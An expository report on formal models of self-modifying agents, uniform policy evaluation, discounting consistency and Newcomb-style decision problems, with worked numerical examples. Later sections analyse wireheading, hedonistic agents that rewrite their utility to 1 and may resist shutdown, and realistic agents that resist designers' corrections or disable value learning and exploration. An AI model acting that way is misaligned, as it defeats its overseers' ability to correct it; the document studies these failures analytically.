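# Uniform policy evaluation in formal models of self-modifying agents, and the effect of an evaluator outside the agent's objective

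## Agents that can rewrite themselves: the basic model

A self-modifying agent can replace the program that chooses its actions, but it needs a standard for judging the replacement. For example, a chess program that can install a new version of itself could judge that version by how many games it would win, or by something that has little to do with winning, such as the length of its code. It could also leave the decision to a tester with its own standards. In most formal work on such agents, the definitions have the agent judge its replacement by the same measure it uses for its ordinary actions, with little comment on this choice. Several of the best-known results about self-modification depend on it.

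### Histories, policies and values

The theory takes its basic model from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. At each time step, the agent picks an action *a* from a finite set, and the environment then returns a percept *e*, which is everything the agent observes at that step. A history *h* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, in the order they occurred.

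A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. A belief ρ gives the agent's probability for each possible next percept, given any history and action, and it may be wrong. A utility function *u* assigns each history a number between 0 and 1 and represents what the agent is meant to achieve. In reinforcement learning, each percept contains a reward, and *u* is the latest reward. In general, *u* can also depend on the agent's own actions and on older percepts.

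Later utility counts for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, utility at step *t* has weight γ^(t−1), so the total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 that limit is 10, and utility from step 51 onwards can change the total by only about 0.05.

The value function V combines all of this. V(π, h) is the discounted utility that the agent expects from history *h* onwards if it follows π, and Q(π, h, a) is the same quantity if it takes action *a* now and follows π afterwards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define the two in terms of each other:

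Q(π, h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π, hae) ]

V(π, h) = Q(π, h, π(h))

Here *hae* is the history *h* extended by the action *a* and the percept *e*, and E averages over the possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities under ρ. The first equation splits the future into the next step and the rest. The second equates the value of following π with the value of taking the action π picks and then continuing with π. A policy is optimal if it achieves the highest possible V at every history.

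Suppose a delivery robot runs for two steps and can either deliver or charge at each. A successful delivery has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0. If the robot doesn't charge first, a delivery at step one succeeds with probability 0.4, and a second delivery at step two succeeds with probability 0.25, whether or not the first succeeded. If it charges first, a delivery at step two succeeds with probability 0.9. Let π be a policy that always delivers at step two, and let γ be 0.9. Then delivering at step one has a Q-value of 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.625, and charging has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the robot should charge first. With γ = 0.5, the Q-values are 0.525 for delivering and 0.45 for charging, so it should deliver first.

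### Making the next policy part of the action

So far the agent cannot change its own policy. Everitt and colleagues make this possible by redefining what an action is. In their policy self-modification model, each action is a pair consisting of a world action, which is what the agent does to its environment, and the name of the policy that will run at the next step. The initial policy therefore picks only the first pair, the policy named in that pair picks the second, and so on. An agent keeps its current policy by naming it again. The history now records the policy names along with the world actions and percepts.

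Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already used a closely related model, in which a policy returns both an action and the next policy.

Give the robot two policies that it can name for step two. Courier always delivers and Idler always charges. With γ = 0.9 again, its four options at step one have these values:

| World action | Successor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Courier | 0.81 |
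| Deliver | Courier | 0.625 |
| Deliver | Idler | 0.4 |
| Charge | Idler | 0 |

The calculation predicts step two using the policy the agent will have by then. An agent that instead assumes it will keep its current policy can rank the pairs quite differently.

The agent picks names for policies, rather than the policies themselves, because there are always more policies than names. The names an agent picks go into its history, and a policy has to give an action for every history. So for each name *p* there is a history in which the agent has just picked *p*, and a policy can take at least two different actions on that history. With *n* names there are therefore at least 2^n policies, which is more than *n* even when *n* is infinite. A nameless policy can also be constructed directly. After the agent picks a name, this policy takes a different action from the one the policy of that name would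 take on the same history. It differs from every named policy on at least one history, so no name refers to it. Everitt and colleagues suggest computer programs as the natural choice of names, with an interpreter to turn each program into a policy. The nameless policies are then the ones that no program computes.

The model also distinguishes self-modification from learning. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and revises it after every reward, which may completely change how the robot behaves in a given state. Everitt and colleagues still count this as following a single policy. The table at any moment depends only on the history up to then, so computing the table from the history and acting on it is one fixed rule from histories to actions. If the agent had an action that altered the learning rule itself,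 using it would be a policy modification.

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, uses a broader definition, under which whether a system modifies itself depends on where one draws its boundary. A model that an outside trainer adjusts does not modify itself, but a larger system that contains its own optimiser may, even if it changes only its parameters. This is a reasonable way to classify systems, but the narrower definition is more useful for the question of standards, because a Q-learner's update rule runs without the agent ever judging or choosing between successors.

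The model assumes that the agent can make any rewrite that has a name, at any time, and that it optimises perfectly. The first assumption does little harm to a safety guarantee, because an agent that avoids bad rewrites when it has every opportunity will also avoid them when it has fewer. The second is harder to relax safely. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep the model but let the agent fall short of the best available value by some small amount ε. They prove that the loss, measured at step *t*, can then grow as fast as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the ceiling. By the discounting figures above, at γ = 0.9, a successor that behaves as badly as possible from step 51 on reduces the value seen from step one by only about 0.05, so an agent that tolerates an error of 0.06 could install it.

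### What the world may not notice

These models also rely heavily on a condition called modification-independence. A function is modification-independent if it gives the same output for any two histories that match once the policy names are removed, leaving only what the agent did in the world and what it saw. Everitt and colleagues assume that both the utility function and the belief are modification-independent.

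Suppose the robot charged at step one and named Courier as its next policy. In a second history it charged, received the same percept and named Idler instead. The two histories differ only in the policy named, so under modification-independence they must have the same utility so far, and a delivery at step two must have the same 0.9 chance of success in both. Their values from here on still differ, because Courier will make the delivery, which gives 0.9, and Idler will not, which gives 0. A rewrite can therefore matter, but only through the world actions it leads to.

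It follows, as Everitt and colleagues prove, that every self-modifying policy has the same value as some ordinary policy that takes the same world actions and never rewrites anything. The result also ensures that an optimal policy with a name is always available, even though some policies lack names. Given the best policy for the ordinary problem, which has no rewriting, one can assign a new name to a policy that takes the same world actions and names itself again at every step. No policy in the enlarged model can do better. Rewriting therefore never gains the agent anything it could not have had by choosing a good policy at the start.

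The condition excludes any utility function that rewards or punishes rewriting as such. Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave out such penalties because they want to show that a well-built agent needs none. They point out that a blanket penalty would also block useful changes, such as a rewrite that speeds up computation and leaves behaviour essentially the same.

The restriction on the belief is harder to accept. Everitt and colleagues call it mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But it rules out every environment that responds to the agent's program rather than only to its behaviour. The model therefore excludes a rewrite that makes the hardware run hotter, if the heat ever affects a percept, and a trading partner who reads the agent's source code before agreeing to a deal. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*,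 study the opposite case, in which the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and change it. For physical machines this is surely more realistic, but it is also much harder to work with. Tětek and colleagues note that once the agent is part of its environment, it may be impossible to define what counts as a self-modification.

### One standard for everything

AIXI is one of two theoretical machines that come up throughout this literature. Hutter (2003) defined it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as an ideal, uncomputable agent that maximises its expected total reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI is by definition separate from its environment and has no action that changes its own program, but researchers have extended it to build several models of self-modification.

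The Gödel machine (Schmidhuber, *Gödel Machines*, 2003) is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Everitt and colleagues give it as an example of policy modification, but it matches their model only loosely, because its utility function accounts for computation time and their model does not represent gains in speed.

In the robot example, a single number determined both whether to charge or deliver and whether Courier or Idler should run next. An agent's designers can separate these decisions. Suppose the robot still chooses its own world actions, but a workshop chooses its successor and always installs the shortest program, which is Idler. The robot can now get 0.4 by delivering at step one and nothing by charging. If it foresees the workshop's choice, it should therefore deliver, whereas before it should have charged. The workshop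 chooses only the successor, but its choice also changes the robot's best world action.

The usual models do not allow for a workshop of this kind. Informally, they assume that a single function ranks everything the agent can choose: what it does in the world, which program succeeds it, and how it simulates or tests that program before installing it. This function is built from one utility function and one forecast of the future. "Uniform policy evaluation" is this report's label for the assumption, not an established term.

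## What it means to judge every choice by one standard

The set C(h) contains everything the agent can choose at a history *h*. Each option combines a world action, the name of a successor, and a method of deliberation, which is how the agent simulates, tests or reasons about possible successors before it installs one. For the delivery robot, one option might be to charge, name Courier as its successor and skip testing.

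Once the agent picks an option *c*, some policy π_c will run from *h* onwards. It covers what the agent does now and what its successors do later. An evaluation functional J assigns a number J(π, h) to each policy at each history, combining a utility function with a forecast. Uniform policy evaluation holds if, at every history, the agent picks an option *c* that maximises

J(π_c, h)

over the whole of C(h). In the basic model, J is the expected discounted utility V. The definition also allows a J that subtracts something for risk or gives later utility unusual weights, provided the same J ranks everything.

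### Three parts that can fail separately

*Same criterion* means that, at any one history, the agent uses a single utility function to rank every option. Suppose the robot instead ranks its world actions by expected deliveries and its successors by how little they will wear down its wheels. It will then install Idler, which never leaves the charger, even though it correctly predicts that Idler will deliver nothing.

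*Same forecast* means that the agent uses a single belief to predict the results of every option, including how a rewrite will change its later behaviour. A robot might care only about deliveries but still expect its present policy, which would deliver at step two, to keep running whichever successor it names. It would then value charging at 0.81 with either successor, and could install Idler by mistake.

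*Full scope* means that the ranking covers actions, successors and methods of deliberation. A robot could have the right goal and the right forecast, but also a fixed rule that it must spend step one testing any successor. It then can't charge, so Courier's delivery at step two succeeds with probability 0.25 and the value falls to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. If the robot already knows how Courier behaves, the test is useless. Charging would be better, with a value of 0.81, but the rule prevents the robot from choosing it.

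Hibbard states the criterion explicitly. He derives his value function for successors from the one for ordinary actions, and his agent picks the pair of action and next policy that maximises it. Everitt and colleagues vary the criterion and the forecast independently and find that both matter. Neither model includes methods of deliberation, so full scope in both covers only actions and successors.

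### What the assumption does not include

Uniform policy evaluation is different from having a utility function that never changes. Suppose the robot's designers make it value deliveries until step 10 and cleaning after that. A functional built on deliveries ranks all its options at step 5, and one built on cleaning ranks them all at step 15. The assumption holds at both steps, although the robot at step 5 might well want to prevent the switch. The assumption fails for the robot whose successor a workshop chooses, even though that robot values deliveries throughout.

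Goal preservation is also a separate matter. An agent preserves its goal if it chooses successors that pursue the same utility function. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to do this, because its goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions also work towards it. Everitt and colleagues formalise his argument and derive goal preservation from conditions on the value function, the utility function and the belief.

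The conclusion can fail under other conditions. Suppose the robot expects to make three more deliveries, and a rival firm offers to make ten in its place if it installs Idler. If the robot's utility function counts deliveries regardless of who makes them, a robot that ranks everything by expected deliveries should accept, even though its successor will place no value on deliveries. The theorem excludes this case because one of its conditions, modification-independence, rules out offers that depend on which program the robot installs.

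The third source of confusion is consistency over time, which compares an agent's choices at different moments. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe time inconsistency as planning an action for a situation, reaching exactly that situation, and then doing something else. An agent subject to two standards can still be consistent. For example, the robot that foresees the workshop's choice delivers at step one and never departs from its plan. Less obviously, an agent with one standard can be inconsistent in at least three ways.

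### A gamble taken once or a hundred times

Consider a risk-averse agent that values a gamble at its mean minus half its standard deviation. Pressing a button yields 0.7 or −0.3, with equal probability. One press has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, so its value is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the agent does not press the button.

The same agent would install a successor that will press the button 100 times, if the presses are independent. The mean grows to 20, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of presses, to 5, so the value is 20 − 2.5 = 17.5. Even two presses would be enough, since their total has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, for a value of about 0.05.

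The agent uses the same functional in both cases, but it ranks a single action in the first and a whole policy in the second, and the two rankings differ on whether to press.

The conflict remains even if the agent plans ahead. Suppose it plans to make all 100 presses itself, deciding each time whether to continue. After 99 presses, it would refuse the last one just as it would refuse a single press, because its earlier winnings add the same amount to both options. Since it can predict this refusal, it should treat the 99th press as the last and refuse that too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first press. An agent that decides press by press therefore gets nothing. To collect the 17.5, it has to install a successor that does not apply the agent's functional at each press, such as one that maximizes only the mean.

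### Present bias and time-consistent discounting

Shefrin (2025), in a chapter on changing utility functions, notes that economists use the term "dynamic inconsistency" both for changing one's mind about risks and for putting things off. The second kind can occur without risk. Suppose an agent gives full weight to today's utility and half weight to utility on any later day. It can have 6 units of utility on day 1 or 10 on day 2. On day 0, these are worth 3 and 5, so the agent plans to wait. On day 1, the 6 counts in full while the 10 is still worth 5, so the agent takes the 6.

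If the agent can predict this on day 0, it has a reason to bind its successor. On that day it values waiting at 5 and giving in at 3, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2 units of utility for a successor that will wait.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when this happens. He considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan at any date. The person might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, or because it is close. Only the second kind of weight changes as the day approaches. Strotz proved that a person whose weights depend on distance in time will keep confirming the original plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that utility *t* periods away has weight k^t for some constant *k*. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the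 same in 1957 as it was in 1956. For the present-biased agent, days 1 and 2 count equally on day 0, but by day 1 the nearer day counts twice as much.

According to Strotz, a person who expects to abandon the plan has two sensible responses. One is precommitment, removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them. The other is consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those the person will actually follow.

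Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example in which these responses have different values. At the first step, an agent weights rewards at steps one, two and three by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it will weight rewards at steps two and three by 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 immediately, or it can take 1 and then choose between 3 at step two and a pair of rewards, 1 at step two and 3 at step three. By its first weights:

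| How the agent plans | Rewards it receives | Value at step one |
|---|---|---|
| Binds its later self | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |
| Plans consistently | 4, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Expects to keep to its plan, but cannot bind itself | 1, 3, 0 | 5 |

An agent that can choose its successor freely can always bind its later self by installing a successor whose weights differ from those the agent would otherwise have had at step two, so it gets the 9.

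Lattimore and Hutter also generalise Strotz's result to agents whose weights can change with age in any way. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives at time *k* to a reward at time *t*. They prove that the agent's plans agree in every environment exactly when, for each *k*, there is a constant α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

The later weights must be the original ones multiplied by a common factor, so that every comparison between future rewards stays the same. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same amount, which is geometric discounting. But weights tied to fixed dates can follow any pattern. For example, an agent that counts all rewards equally until step 1,000 and ignores everything afterwards is consistent.

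An agent that always looks the same distance ahead does not judge every choice by one standard, and it can do extremely badly. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows from 1/2 at step one to 2/3 at step two, 3/4 at step three, and so on. If the agent cares only about the current step and the next, waiting one more step always looks better, so it waits forever and gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would collect 3/4 at step three, because waiting for the 4/5 at step four would then be worth only 0.72.

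Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent aware of its inconsistency could treat its future selves as players in a game, and they prove that there is always a policy from which no single player wants to deviate. The waiting example has two such policies, collecting at odd steps for a reward of 1/2 and collecting at even steps for 2/3. Telling an agent to plan consistently therefore doesn't always determine which policy it should follow, which they count as another reason to use consistent weights in the first place.

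Small inconsistencies are less worrying. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, by adding up how much the weights differ from one time to another. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cannot cause much loss through such inconsistency.

### A successor that decides differently

The third conflict comes from the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

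Causal decision theory ranks actions by the effects they cause. Taking both boxes cannot change what is already inside them and always yields $1,000 more than taking one, so a causal decision theorist takes both. Suppose, though, that the agent can rewrite itself before the predictor examines its program, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. A successor that takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one that takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The rewrite causes the prediction, so by its own standard the agent should install the successor that takes one box. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the same reversal, in which the agent would overwrite its source code in advance but takes both boxes if it meets the problem unchanged.

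In an example from Everitt, Leike and Hutter, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The fine is larger than the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes, so a causal agent that has signed will take one box. The agent will sign before the predictor makes its prediction, but not afterward.

The timing of the rewrite also determines which successor the agent prefers. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent rewriting itself at time *t* would choose a successor that forever optimises according to the causal picture at *t*. In Newcomb's problem, this successor should take one box if the predictor examines the program after *t*, since the rewrite can influence that prediction, and both boxes if the predictor examined it earlier.

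Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that a correct decision theory should recommend its own use, and that a theory that tells agents to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate. Defenders of taking both boxes reply that this is the rational choice even if it leaves the agent poorer. In a 2009 survey that Everitt, Leike and Hutter cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Either way, the agent has judged its successor by the same standard as its actions and picked one that will decide differently than it does.

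Evidential decision theory, the main rival, treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the world, so it recommends taking one box. It has a related difficulty, because it leaves open how much of the agent's plan should count as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter compare a version that uses only the next action with one that uses the whole future policy. In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may later meet a kitten. Two agents with the same utility function and the same model of the world then choose differently. The agent that uses its whole policy as evidence would not pet the kitten, so it concludes that it is probably healthy and skips the doctor, while the agent that uses only its next action sees the doctor.

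This particular disagreement disappears for causal agents. Everitt, Leike and Hutter prove that fixing the agent's whole future policy gives the same forecast of the next percept as fixing only its next action, since later actions cannot cause earlier percepts. This result does not cover a rewrite, because a rewrite is an earlier event that the predictor can observe.

Even a causal agent that ranks whole strategies does not always reach a stable choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines a version of the problem with an added insurance bet, which the agent can approach in two stages or as a single choice of strategy. Causal decision theory is unstable on either approach, because once the agent supposes that it will choose the option that looked best, it can no longer tell that this option is best.

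### Building a plan's value from its continuations

In each of these cases, improving a later part of the plan can make the whole plan worse. In the button case, stopping after one press has value 0 and pressing again has value −0.05, yet the whole plan has a higher value with the second press than without it. For the present-biased agent, taking the 6 is better when judged on day 1 but worse when judged from day 0. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever they contain, but a program that does so makes the opaque box likely to be empty.

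The missing condition is that one can calculate the value of a plan from the values of its continuations, and that improving any continuation improves the plan. Formally, there must be a function G such that

J(π, h) = G( h, a, the values J(π, hae) for every percept *e* ),

where *a* is the action that π takes at *h*, and G increases strictly with the value of every continuation that has a positive probability. G can also use the probabilities of the percepts, but these may depend only on *h* and *a*, and not on what the plan does later.

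To see why the condition prevents the conflict, suppose a plan is best at *h*, but after some percept that could occur, the agent would prefer another continuation. Switching to that continuation after the percept, and leaving the rest of the plan alone, raises the value at the later history. By the condition, it also raises the value at *h*, so the original plan was not the best one there. The same argument works over any finite number of steps, so an agent with a best plan never has a reason to depart from it, or to give anything up to create a successor that cannot depart from it.

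Expected discounted utility satisfies the condition as long as percept probabilities don't depend on later choices, because V(π, h) then rises whenever any later value rises.

An agent can satisfy the condition and still be risk-averse. For example, an agent that maximises the expected square root of its final wealth will turn down some gambles with a positive mean. Its value at any point is still the average of its values one step later, because the history records its wealth so far.

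Other attitudes to risk are harder to accommodate. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that calculating backwards from the last step cannot optimise distorted means, which are averages that give some outcomes more or less weight than their true probability. For some other measures, such as the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, researchers get round the problem by adding the reward collected so far to the description of the current situation. This finds the plan that is best at the start, but an agent that applies the measure afresh halfway through may disagree with that plan. With exponential utility and discounting, the backward calculation works only if the agent changes the measure at every step, so keeping the same measure throughout can make an agent inconsistent.

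A self-modifying agent that violates the condition can often repair itself with one rewrite, if it can predict the conflict. The present-biased agent can install a successor that keeps the weight day 0 gave to each date, so that days 1 and 2 still count equally. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, that successor is consistent from then on. The causal agent of Soares and Fallenstein does something similar when it freezes the causal picture at the moment of rewriting. In both cases, uniform policy evaluation leads the agent to replace its way of judging.

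Hibbard avoids this outcome by giving his self-modifying agent a constant discount factor, because his recursive formulas require it. His ordinary agent can weight future utility by almost any function of its distance from the present. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem provides a stronger reason for the constant factor. With any other weights that depend only on distance, the agent's later choices would conflict with its plan in some environment, and it could then gain by installing a successor unlike itself. The model of Everitt and colleagues also uses a constant discount factor, so if their agents still choose bad successors, the cause must be the utility function they apply or the policy they expect to run.

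## Which utility and which forecast: three value functions compared

Omohundro argued informally for goal preservation in *The basic AI drives* (2008) and explained the reasoning in a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). When an agent changes its own software, it changes everything it will do from then on. A faster algorithm therefore helps it permanently, but even a slight change to its goal does lasting harm, as judged by the goal it has now. An agent that loves books should refuse a rewrite that would make it want to burn them, because it can foresee that it would then burn books.

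An agent can count even an innocent addition to its utility function as damage. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, describes a chess robot that would resist anyone who tried to add checkers, because it would then play less chess.

In the lecture, Omohundro listed three exceptions, which arise because a physical agent has to store its utility function somewhere. An agent might care about the stored function itself, for example by valuing the time during which that function is zero. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory, if it expects never to need them. It might also make itself value revenge and show this to a potential attacker as a deterrent, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman. In each case the agent still uses its current goal to decide whether to change that goal. All three exceptions fall outside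 the formal models below, in which storing a program uses no resources and neither utility nor percepts depend on which program the agent stores.

Omohundro also doubted that designers could prevent self-modification by making an agent averse to changing its code. The agent could build a second machine to run the new code, or add an interpreter on top of its own program and change only what the interpreter runs. If he is right, any protection has to come from the agent's ordinary goal.

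### Hibbard's proof and its tie-breaking rule

Hibbard proved a version of this claim in 2012. If a policy π picks the action *a* and the next policy π′ at history *h*, its value in his model is

V(π, h) = u(h) + γ · E[ V(π′, hae) ]

so the calculation follows the policy that will really be running at each step. Proposition 4 of his paper states that the agent that maximises this value, π*, will always pick itself as the next policy. The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds the assumption that the agent has enough computing power to calculate all these values.

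The proof is by contradiction. Suppose π* replaces itself with another policy at some history. Since π* switches only for a strict gain, the replacement must have a higher value than π* would have after the same action. Both values are averages over the possible percepts, so the replacement must do strictly better than π* after at least one percept. But π* would pick the best available pair at that point too, so no policy can do strictly better.

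Hibbard took the strict-gain rule from Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine also switches programs only for a strict improvement. He found the rule reasonable because switching takes effort, which is wasted if nothing is gained. The proposition depends on the rule because, without it, the agent could switch to any policy whose value ties with its own, and whether that is safe depends on how the agent calculates the values.

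In Hibbard's model, the agent can improve its beliefs even if it never changes its policy. Hibbard argued that an agent cannot use its current predictions of the future to judge whether another way of predicting would be more accurate. It has to compare predictions with its past observations, and he built this comparison into the agent's definition rather than leaving it as a choice. The agent's beliefs therefore improve by a standard other than expected utility, even though expected utility ranks every action and successor in the model.

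### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee and an account of what goes wrong in agents that lack it. They added a second model, in which the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and its later self acts optimally for that function. This still leaves the agent a wide choice of behavior, because every ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would take and 0 otherwise.

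Suppose that an action *a* installs the utility function u′, and that the policy π′ will run as a result. An agent could value the action in any of these ways:

Hedonistic: Q(π, h, a) = E[ u′(hae) + γ · V(π, hae) ]

Ignorant: Q(π, h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π, hae) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π′, hae) ]

The value of following a policy is the value of the action it picks. In the ignorant and realistic equations, *u* is the agent's current utility function, which it uses to evaluate every future step. A hedonistic agent instead evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The realistic Q does not need a separate policy π, since the action already determines which policy runs next.

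| Value function | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to run | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Seeks it | Caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Avoids it | Resisting changes by its designers |

The ignorant equation is the basic model's equation, unchanged. A designer who assumes that actions affect only the outside world will naturally use it, and it works well until the agent finds a way to alter itself. An agent can make the same mistake even if its model of the world includes its own code, because the error is in how it calculates value.

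Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A numerical example shows how each agent would value this command. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that honest play earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Suppose also that after the change the agent stops playing, because its new utility function gives it no reason to continue, and earns no further reward. The agent might have to give up a move to type the command, or it might make the change and a normal move in the same step, as the formal model allows.

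| Value function | Keep playing | Change utility instead of moving | Change utility and move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at every step, for the maximum total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing honestly whatever it types, so it expects to lose at most one move by typing the command. The realistic agent predicts that it will stop playing and judges this by the rewards it cares about now. Everitt and colleagues also measure an agent's performance by its original utility function and the policies that actually run, so the realistic row also gives the true value of each option.

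### A wrong criterion and a wrong forecast

Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 14) that a policy that always installs the constant utility function 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever it does in the world. No utility function can give more than 1 at any time, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that limit.

The hedonistic equation also contains a wrong forecast, because it assumes that π will keep choosing the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds even if the agent predicts its later policies accurately, so correcting the forecast does not help. In the chess example, a hedonistic agent could foresee that it will stop playing and still value the change at 10, because by then it will be satisfied with anything. The criterion is at fault because it judges each option by the utility function that option would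 install, so the options are not compared by the same standard.

Everitt and colleagues worry most about a hedonistic agent that, after changing its utility function, cares only about continuing to run so it can enjoy its new utility, since such an agent could be hard to stop. A hedonistic agent might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open when each outcome would occur.

An agent with a sound criterion can still take some shortcuts. Omohundro described a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it can increase that number without playing. This is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The robot would still be following its current utility function, so no theorem about preserving that function can rule this out. Similarly, the realistic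 chess agent will not replace its utility function, but it might alter the chess program so that the program sends a reward of 1 after every move.

Theorem 15 compares two policies that are identical except that they install different successors after some history. It shows that an ignorant agent gives both policies the same value if utilities, percepts and all the policies involved do not depend on any record of past rewrites. The agent expects its present policy to choose every later action in either case, and nothing else in its calculation depends on the successor's name.

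An ignorant agent is therefore indifferent between damaging itself and not, like the delivery robot that expected to keep its present policy whichever successor it named. Whether the agent damages itself depends on how it breaks ties.

### What the realistic agent guarantees

The positive result, Theorem 16, concerns an agent whose initial policy π₁ maximises the realistic value. Under modification-independence, Everitt and colleagues prove that at every history the agent actually reaches, the policy π_t then running chooses as well as the original policy would have:

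Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

Both sides are realistic values under the original utility function. The agent may rewrite itself many times, but each successor must perform equally well as measured by that function.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the running policy picks an optimal action, and this action installs a successor that would choose a suboptimal action after some percept *e*. The agent could have taken the same world action but installed π₁, which would have been strictly better after *e* and at least as good after every other percept. Because the belief gives every percept a positive probability, installing π₁ has a strictly higher value, so the original action was not optimal. The successor must therefore choose optimally after every percept, and the same argument applies to whatever it installs next. The comparison is valid because, under modification-independence,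 replacing the successor with π₁ changes only which policy acts next.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the initial policy performs well almost by definition, since the realistic value and their measure of performance are the same quantity. The theorem also shows that no later policy can undermine that performance.

The result covers only the histories the agent reaches. Suppose a realistic chess agent opens by moving its king's pawn. It could install a successor that would resign immediately if the record showed the game opening with the queen's pawn. This flaw does no harm, since the agent knows which pawn it moved. It would matter only if something outside the model, such as a corrupted memory, gave the successor a false record.

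Tětek and colleagues derive the same equation more briefly from their own work, but they claim only that it holds "almost surely" (with probability 1), and write that the stronger version has easy counterexamples. These would have to involve percepts with probability zero, after which the agent could let its successor do anything. But both papers define beliefs so that every percept has a positive probability. With a finite set of percepts, every finite sequence then has a positive probability too, so the two versions are equivalent. The objection would be valid for a model in which the agent could consider some percepts impossible.

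Theorem 16 improves on Hibbard's proposition mainly by dropping the strict-gain rule, under which an agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard establishes only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, and that this is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent never sees a strict gain from changing its successor alone, so the rule would keep it as it is. Without the rule, it might install a successor that never plays chess again. A realistic agent can break ties in any way, because every successor that ties with the original is as good as the original. Theorem 16 is therefore clearly more useful to a designer who wants to know that nothing can go wrong.

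Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its current utility function. With the corrected version of the hedonistic agent included, their results cover every combination of current or future utility function with current or future policy. They do not cover value functions of a different form, such as that of the risk-averse agent that would press a button a hundred times but not once. That agent meets both conditions and still has a reason to install a successor unlike itself.

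"Harmless" also means harmless by the original utility function. A realistic agent can resist correction, and it can also undo parts of its design that its designers wanted to keep. For example, designers may intend its utility function to change as it learns what people value. The agent judges its future by its current function, so it would rather install a successor that has stopped learning. Designers may also make an agent occasionally try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. If those actions lower expected utility, the agent has a reason to remove them, and it would decide this using the same picture of the world that the random actions were meant to test.

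### Agents that optimise imperfectly

All these results assume perfect optimisation. Tětek and colleagues compare four kinds of imperfect agent. An ε-optimiser falls short of the best available value by up to ε. An ε-misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε. An ε-ignorant agent also optimises perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to the next percept are wrong by up to ε. An impatient agent has a discount factor γ lower than the correct one, γ*.

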